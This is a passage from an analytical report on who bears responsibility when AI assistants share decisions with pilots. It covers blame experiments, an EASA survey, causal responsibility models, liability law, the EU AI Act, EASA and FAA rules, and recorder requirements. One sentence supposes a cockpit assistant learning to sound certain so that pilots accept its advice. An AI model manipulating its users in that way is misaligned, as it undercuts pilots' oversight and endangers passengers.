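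The table gives the average share of responsibility that participants assigned to the person. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Experiment | Whose responsibility | Partner was an AI | Partner was human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
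| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

(For serious harm in the second experiment, the paper also gives 65.6, but its other statistics fit 64.6.)

In every comparison, participants held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they were that person themselves. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, but six results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

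Participants varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. Some people apparently assigned nearly all the responsibility to the human, while others assigned it to the machine. The slider forced participants to divide responsibility between the two team members, so they could not blame the bank or the software company, or hold both members fully responsible.

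Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the person's share of responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answers. The later experiments found no evidence that the effect came from feeling threatened by AI or from thinking the AI lacked a mind.

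If autonomy explains why people blame the human, that blame should decrease as machines gain authority. At EASA's Level 2B, where the machine can make some decisions without approval, the public might begin to blame the machine while EASA still held the pilot accountable. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority.

### Why other studies find people blaming the machine

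Nyilasy and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people reacted negatively to the machine. Some of that research was about whether people would keep relying on a machine, which they can stop doing without thinking it deserves blame. In 2015, for example, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes.

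Tripat Gill's 2020 experiments are closer. Participants found harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when a self-driving car made the decision than when they were driving, because they assigned responsibility to the car. But unlike the loan officer, who shared the work, the person in the self-driving car had no part in the decision.

A third study helps reconcile these results. In 2020 Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

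People therefore seem to blame the machine when it clearly failed or acted alone, and the human when both failed or nobody knows which one did. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. If this explanation is right, the public would probably blame the pilot in the first days after an accident, when little is known. That would help turn pilots into moral crumple zones. Evidence that a machine had mislabelled an old weather report could then shift the blame to the machine.

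### What aviation professionals told EASA

People who work in aviation may judge these cases differently from an online panel. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals, more than three quarters of whom had over ten years' experience. They responded by January 2024, so their views predate much of today's AI. EASA recruited them through its AI community and online, and about 76 percent worked directly with AI, so they don't represent ordinary pilots well.

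They rated eight imaginary scenarios for comfort, trust and acceptance, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Scenario | Average |
|---|---|
| AI assigns airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| An AI controller works with a human controller | 4.71 |
| AI assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI automatically abandons a landing | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
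| AI inspects an aircraft's structure | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
| AI takes over a controller's role, and the controller loses skills | Below 4.18 |

Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so several of these ratings are barely positive. Although the pilot could override the automatic go-around (in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away), only half of those who answered would accept it. 34 percent would not, and the rest had no opinion. One objector asked, "will the crew be exempt from AI system errors?"

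Of these professionals, 52 percent would accept the monitoring of a lone pilot and 35 percent would not. The scenario described a single-pilot airliner, but the question was only about monitoring, so the answers don't show that half accept single-pilot airliners.

The survey's best-known result is that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. EASA (2025) announced this figure and CAPA repeated it as 66.7 percent, but Berlenga also gives the number as 171 of 231, which is 74 percent. Either figure makes respondents seem more opposed than they were, because each could reject any of eight scenarios. If a third of respondents had rejected each scenario, independently of their other answers, about 96 percent would have rejected at least one.

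The survey also asked respondents to imagine that they were a human controller working with an AI controller that failed and let two aircraft get too close. They chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control organisation | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
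| Manufacturer | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human controller | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Few respondents chose the human. This fits Awad's finding, because the question stated that the AI had failed, but it may also reflect sympathy for a colleague or self-interest. The AI was not on the list, so the result can't show whether professionals would blame a machine. All but four of the 231 respondents wanted accountability for such systems to be regulated.

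EASA has also planned a survey of the public for 2026. According to the Romanian site Money.ro, it covers automatic drone landings, pre-flight air traffic planning, predictive maintenance, self-taxiing aircraft, and airport planning. As of early October 2026, there are no confirmed results. The taxiing scenario could be the most useful for comparing the public with professionals, because it is the only one in which a machine would control an airliner.

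### Calculating responsibility with a causal model

A structural causal model is one way to estimate how much difference a machine made to an outcome, which surveys can't establish. The model contains variables, such as the weather, the assistant's advice and the chosen airport, with equations for how each depends on the others. Chance factors account for the remaining variation. An analyst can work out what would have happened under another arrangement by changing an equation, keeping the chance factors the same and recalculating.

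Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare two arrangements. In one, the machine decides when it is confident and asks a person when it isn't. In the other, the person always decides. The blameworthiness of introducing the machine is:

blameworthiness = max(0, P(bad outcome with the machine) − P(bad outcome with the person alone))

Suppose a model replays 1,000 diversions under both arrangements, with the same weather and faults each time.

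| With the assistant | Pilot alone | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Good airport | Good airport | 966 |
| Good airport | Bad airport | 4 |
| Bad airport | Good airport | 12 |
| Bad airport | Bad airport | 18 |

The arrangement with the assistant leads to 30 bad choices in 1,000 flights and the pilot alone makes 22, so the assistant's blameworthiness is 0.030 − 0.022, or 0.008. This figure reflects only the net effect: the assistant caused 12 flights to go wrong and saved four others. If it had saved 12, its blameworthiness would be zero, even though it would still have sent 12 flights to bad airports.

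Qi and colleagues therefore also classify each bad outcome by whether the pilot alone would have chosen well. The pilot would have done so in 12 of the 30 cases, which they call avoidable, but not in the other 18, which they call inevitable. They hold the machine and the designer of its rule for requesting help responsible for the avoidable outcomes. Responsibility for an inevitable outcome depends on whether the machine asked the pilot for help. If it asked in five of the 18 cases, the pilot is responsible for those five. The machine and the designer are responsible for the other 13, even though asking would not have helped, because in Qi and colleagues' view a responsible machine should have considered asking.

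In a test on chest X-rays, the method found 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The machine had requested help with only two of the inevitable errors, so the method assigned responsibility for 156 of the 158 errors to the machine and its designer. A stronger neural network stood in for the doctor, so the test did not show how well the method handles human judgement.

The calculation is useful because it separates harm that the machine added from harm that would have happened anyway. The rules for assigning responsibility are less convincing. On the last flight of the drone experiment, the system handed control to a person, and every available action led to a crash. The rules would class the crash as inevitable and hold that person responsible, even if they had only one option. That responsibility may be a duty that came with the role, but it is hard to defend as moral blame.

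The rules can also be too lenient. If a pilot follows the assistant's bad advice but would have chosen well alone, the rules assign responsibility to the machine and the designer, even if the pilot could easily have checked the advice. Qi and colleagues also allow blameworthiness to decrease if the machine saves time or money, but it is unclear why passengers should blame an airline less for a risk because taking it saved the airline money.

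Real investigators would first need to know what the pilot would have done without the machine. Simulator tests with other crews could give a probability, but they could not establish what that pilot would have done that night.

### From online panels to pilots, investigators and juries

None of these experiments tested how pilots, accident investigators or jurors assign blame. The drone participants needed no flying experience, and nobody was hurt when they failed. Pilots have accepted command and trained for it, so they might feel responsible even when they have only one option. But they might also recognise more easily that nobody could have prevented the crash.

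Stated responsibility may not predict behaviour either. An airline with a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes, relies on its pilots to report problems. A pilot who takes the blame for a machine's error might report their own mistake and leave out the machine's. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend studying whether the effect they found changes people's willingness to report errors. That willingness would matter more to an airline than how people rate responsibility on a slider.

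The findings of the loan experiments probably apply least to official investigators. Participants read a few sentences and had no evidence about who had made the mistake, whereas investigators have flight recordings and months to work, and their job is to find causes. Even so, investigators may look harder for a pilot's error if they already suspect one.

Jurors most resemble online participants, because they are ordinary people judging someone else's actions. But jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive legal instructions and discuss the case before they decide. A more realistic test would give mock juries the same accident file with either an AI or a human co-pilot, and let them also hold the airline and the manufacturer responsible.

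## How law and regulators assign responsibility

Judges and jurors in a case about a shared decision start from rules that put one person in charge of each flight. This person is the pilot-in-command under international rules and the commander under European airline rules.

### The commander's final authority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the worldwide rules of the air. These rules give the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command", and make that pilot responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". The EU has adopted both provisions, and its airline rules make the commander responsible for the safety of everyone on board. In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal flight rules makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the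 "final authority" over it.

Under these rules, the commander's responsibility doesn't depend on who or what moves the controls. If an Airbus autopilot flies a collision-avoidance climb, the commander is as responsible for it as if the first officer had flown it. A machine that acts first therefore doesn't reduce the commander's legal authority. But the commander can't use that authority over an action that ends before they notice it, so a court would have to look at what they did before and after it.

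A 1992 US decision, *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs*, offers a possible test. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals from pilots penalised by the FAA, ruled that relying on a colleague excuses a captain only if the task was the colleague's job, the captain had no duty or ability to check the information independently, and there was no reason to doubt it.

In the runway overrun described earlier, the assistant marked a two-hour-old weather report as current. The pilot would probably pass the Board's test, because gathering the weather was the assistant's job, the tower had closed and the label looked normal. But if the airline's manual required pilots to confirm the weather from another source, the pilot could fail, even if they had been too busy to check. An airline could therefore shift legal responsibility onto its pilots by adding a sentence to its manual. The Board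 wrote the test for human colleagues, so it is uncertain whether the Board would treat a machine the same way.

*Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, from the European pilots' association ECA, calls the pilot the "final arbiter" of decisions that affect safety. That status protects a pilot who refuses a machine's advice, but it also makes that pilot the first person a regulator will question.

The law treats a commander on the ground much like one in the cockpit. The US rules for small drones give the remote pilot in command "final authority" in almost the same words as the rules for pilots on board. This suits one operator with one drone, but an operator with six air taxis would be in command of all six at once, including any whose alert the operator had not yet dealt with.

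EU drone rules already cover some flights without a pilot. If nobody can intervene in the flight, the operating company doesn't have to name a remote pilot, but it must allocate a remote pilot's duties and responsibilities for every phase of the flight. This seems better than naming someone as commander of a flight they can't control.

### One passenger's claim

Suppose a passenger injures her back in the overrun, and a court values her injuries and lost income at 400,000 special drawing rights (SDR), or more than half a million dollars. The SDR is a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on major currencies. The flight was international, so she can claim against the airline under the Montreal Convention of 1999.

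A passenger who claims 400,000 SDR from an airline must show that an accident on board, or while she was boarding or leaving the aircraft, caused her a bodily injury. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. For the first 151,880 SDR, the threshold since December 2024, the airline's only defence is that she contributed to her own injury. It can avoid paying the other 248,120 SDR if it proves that neither it nor its employees and agents were at fault, or that a third party was solely to blame.

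Passengers could recover less compensation when a machine replaces a crew member. If a human first officer carelessly reported old weather as current, the airline would have to pay a passenger's damages in full, because the first officer is its employee. A machine can't be negligent in law, so if it made the same mistake and no person at the airline was careless, the airline might owe the passenger nothing above 151,880 SDR. The airline would still have to prove that it had chosen and maintained the system carefully and trained its pilots properly, which would be difficult if it had cut the training from a day to an hour. This is an inference from the wording of the Montreal Convention, and courts may disagree.

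She can also sue the company that made the assistant, as families of 737 MAX victims sued Boeing. The Convention does not stop the airline from recovering what it pays from others at fault. How much it recovers may depend on its purchase contract, which may cap the supplier's liability.

New EU rules should make her claim against the maker easier. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, even if the accident happens later. If the airline installed the assistant in 2025, the old rules would apply to an overrun in 2030, unless an update had changed the software so much that it legally counted as a new product.

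The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Its preamble gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system, which is much like a weather feed. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, so the data supplier could argue that it supplied only information. If the assistant's software generated the false label, a claim based on the label would be easier to make than one based on the data.

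A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and she has shown that it is likely. This could help claimants when the product relies on a neural network whose behaviour even its designers can't trace.

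A mistake by the pilot wouldn't reduce what the company owed her. However, the company could escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence might protect the maker of a network that misclassified standing water as dry tarmac because of an unusual reflection. The airline could not claim for its damaged aircraft under the directive, which excludes property used only for business.

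### How the EU's AI Act reaches aviation

The directive applies after someone is hurt, while the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to prevent harm. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that, when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account".

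Those requirements include risk management, data quality, automatic logs and human oversight. The phrase "taken into account" lets the Commission adapt them, which is sensible because a cockpit differs from a recruitment office. It also means that a pilot can't rely on the Act alone to demand a particular override. Some oversight requirements are conditional even where they apply directly. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm article from In Principle, notes that systems need built-in limits and guidance for the people overseeing them only "where appropriate".

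As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is broader and lists seventeen sets of rules for amendment, including those on airline operations and crew licensing. The airline-operations rules contain the commander's duties, so a European change in who answers for an airline flight would probably appear there.

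### EASA's proposed AI rules

EASA published the first proposal under this plan, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its replies to the comments. It planned a second proposal for 2026, but its publication had not been confirmed as of early October.

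The first proposal sets general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA told Halldale that the second proposal would connect those standards to existing aviation regulations. Until then, the first proposal leaves the commander's legal duties unchanged.

EASA wants human operators to understand a system's limits and be able to intervene safely. Its requirements depend on how much authority the system has and how badly a failure would affect safety. EASA would not allow systems to learn during flight, and companies would have to introduce new versions through a documented process. Investigators could then identify the version on board and the people who approved it, which would help settle who was responsible.

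The human-factors rules would cover over-reliance, which EASA had earlier treated partly as an ethical matter. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, Waller, shows this move. The slides also show how EASA links its ethics requirements, which include privacy, unfair bias and skill loss, to articles of the AI Act.

According to Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the ethics assessment for Level 2 systems would also have to rule out any risk that the machine creates emotional attachment, encourages addictive behaviour or manipulates the user. For cockpit assistants, manipulation is a more realistic concern than addiction, for instance if an assistant learned that pilots accept its advice more readily when it sounds certain.

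Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, the applicant would assess whether users might lose skills and reduce the risk through training. In the agency's survey of professionals, 89 percent of respondents wanted the skill-loss scenario regulated. Yearly classroom training would do little for a pilot who no longer keeps track of the flight mentally. A stronger rule would require airlines to measure the skills and give pilots regular flights or simulator sessions without the assistant.

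Even more respondents, 93 percent, wanted regulation of the system that monitors a lone pilot's body. Such a system may be needed to detect incapacitation, but it collects health data about an employee. The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble says that fatigue is not an emotion, citing systems that detect it in professional pilots as an example, so the ban shouldn't prevent fatigue monitoring.

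The harder problem is what happens to the monitoring data afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA accept that monitoring could improve safety but want participation to be voluntary and the data never to be used punitively. Voluntary participation is hard to reconcile with a single-pilot airliner, whose safety case might depend on every pilot wearing or facing a sensor. The ban on punitive use is easier to support, because a pilot who expects a fatigue alert to end up in a disciplinary file has a reason to defeat the sensor.

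### Who answers at Level 3

At Level 3 the machine has full authority, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post on EASA's 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03. Replacing the human monitor with a separate system could satisfy the AI Act's oversight requirement, but it can't settle who is accountable. Even if the monitoring system could order a landing, it couldn't explain that decision to a victim's family or pay damages.

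The post covers only the opening chapters of a non-binding 239-page draft and describes no rule on who is accountable at this level. Later chapters may say more, but in its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed "Who remains responsible" under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask.

In an earlier Aviation Week article, *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain said that no Level 3 system would "fully escape human oversight", because full oversight of the design phase would be mandatory. Engineers and regulators would therefore answer for the design, but someone must still decide to operate the aircraft on a given day.

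The operating company is the best candidate to answer for decisions shared between people and machines. EU airlines must already appoint an accountable manager, a senior executive with the power to pay for whatever safety requires. That executive couldn't choose a diversion airport in flight, but could refuse to let the airline operate an aircraft whose limits nobody understood. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that aviation has to define the authority under which autonomous machines operate, as well as certify them. A flight permit could define that authority, for example by allowing an air taxi to choose a new landing pad but requiring a person's approval before it takes off again.

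A white paper from JARUS, an international group of drone regulators, leaves liability and legal authority to each country's legal system, so the same failure could have different consequences in different countries. There may be time to resolve these differences. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expected no approval at Level 3A before 2035 and none at 3B until 2050, though this is a second-hand account.

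The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which has no confirmed replacement, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so people may exercise much of that judgment long before the aircraft takes off.

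### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no confirmed counterpart to EASA's proposal. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the agency chose to work within its existing rules, move in small steps and rely on industry standards. Engineers and regulators would learn from individual projects, such as the Collins altitude adviser.

The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA considers AI a tool and assigns responsibility to the people who design and use it. EASA also holds a person accountable at Level 2, but unlike the FAA, it has a category in which the machine has partial authority. The FAA's approach makes it harder for a company to blame its software. However, a general proposal like EASA's gives pilots' unions and other outsiders more opportunity to comment before the first approvals set a precedent.

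US airline rules already make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing a flight, and either may lose a licence over a bad decision. A machine that replaced the dispatcher would hold no licence, so the FAA would have to decide whether the captain should take full responsibility or the airline should name someone else to share it.

The FAA has begun to move responsibility for drone flights from pilots to companies. Under its August 2025 proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight, the company would be responsible for the operation and would appoint a supervisor, along with coordinators who could intervene in flights. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's licence. This suits small drones that fly themselves, but it is a weak precedent for airliners, where a person on board can still help.

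(A July 2026 AI policy from the US Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, covers only how the department's own staff use AI.)

### Just culture when the error was joint

Airlines rely on a just culture to learn about mistakes that hurt nobody. EU law defines this as a culture in which people are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

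These protections don't stop criminal prosecutions, such as those after the loss of Air France 447. They mainly affect employers and regulators.

When a pilot and an automated system both contributed to an error, the airline can ask whether other pilots with the same training would have accepted the same advice from the same screen, as most did in the Hamburg diversion experiment. If so, it would be punishing the pilot for responding normally to its own equipment.

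Airlines also have to treat pilots the same way whether they accept or reject the machine's advice. If an airline excuses pilots who followed bad advice but disciplines one who rejected good advice, its pilots will soon learn that agreeing with the machine is safer for their careers. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability could likewise encourage people to choose the option that is easiest to defend over the one with the best outcome. They propose letting AI offer options but never a single answer. That would leave the choice with the pilot, but if the machine ranked the options, the pilot might feel the same pressure to take the top one.

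To be useful, an incident report must cover what the machine did as well as what the pilot did. If a pilot reports only "I chose a wet runway", the remedy may seem to be more training. Adding that "the screen marked a two-hour-old report as current" suggests checking every aircraft with that software. EU reporting duties already extend to people who design and maintain aircraft, so an engineer who discovers the false label should be able to report it without fear. The company might be less willing to report it, because doing so could help an injured passenger prove a defect.

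### What the recorders would have to keep

Employers and courts need to know what the pilot saw to judge a shared decision fairly. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed its user at any moment. EASA told Halldale that its proposal would require organisations to keep traceable records for investigations. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

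The table applies this to the overrun. The list is inferred from what investigators would need to know, and no rule yet requires all of it.

| What investigators need to know | Record that would show it | Typical airliner today |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew said and heard | Cockpit voice recording | Recorded |
| How the aircraft moved and which automatic modes were on | Flight data recording | Recorded |
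| What the screen showed, including which page was open | Copy of the display | Usually missing |
| Which weather report the assistant used, and its age | The assistant's inputs, with times | No standard requirement |
| Which airports it considered and rejected | Its full output | No standard requirement |
| Which software and data were installed | Version numbers | In maintenance records, if they are complete |
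| Whether the pilot checked the advice before accepting it | Button presses, with times | Partly recorded |

ICAO standards now require large airliners to record the crew's screens and switch movements, but only for new designs whose makers applied for certification in 2023 or later. An airline that added an assistant to an older type might have no such recording.

Many older voice recorders keep only the last two hours of audio, while ICAO requires 25 hours on large airliners that entered service from 2022. A two-hour recording would include the discussion before the overrun but not a handover ten hours earlier, when one pilot told another that the weather feed seemed slow.

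A frozen network's output is repeatable, so investigators who have the exact software and inputs can run the decision again. A diversion assistant that used 200 eight-byte numbers and stored them every second for 25 hours would need only 144 megabytes. A network that watches a high-definition camera at ten frames a second would need about 5.6 terabytes over the same period without compression. Compression would reduce that greatly, but it could also change the small details that caused the network's mistake. Designers could save uncompressed images only around each alert, but they would then lose the moments when the network should have raised an alert and didn't.

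Replaying the software can't show what the pilot understood. To learn that, investigators would need the voice recording and an interview with the pilot, who will speak more freely if the answers can't be used as evidence of guilt. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The rules also restrict the release of cockpit recordings unless the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations.

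If only the manufacturer can decode the machine's logs, investigators depend on a company that may have to pay for the accident. Regulators could avoid this by requiring manufacturers to publish the log format before the system is approved.
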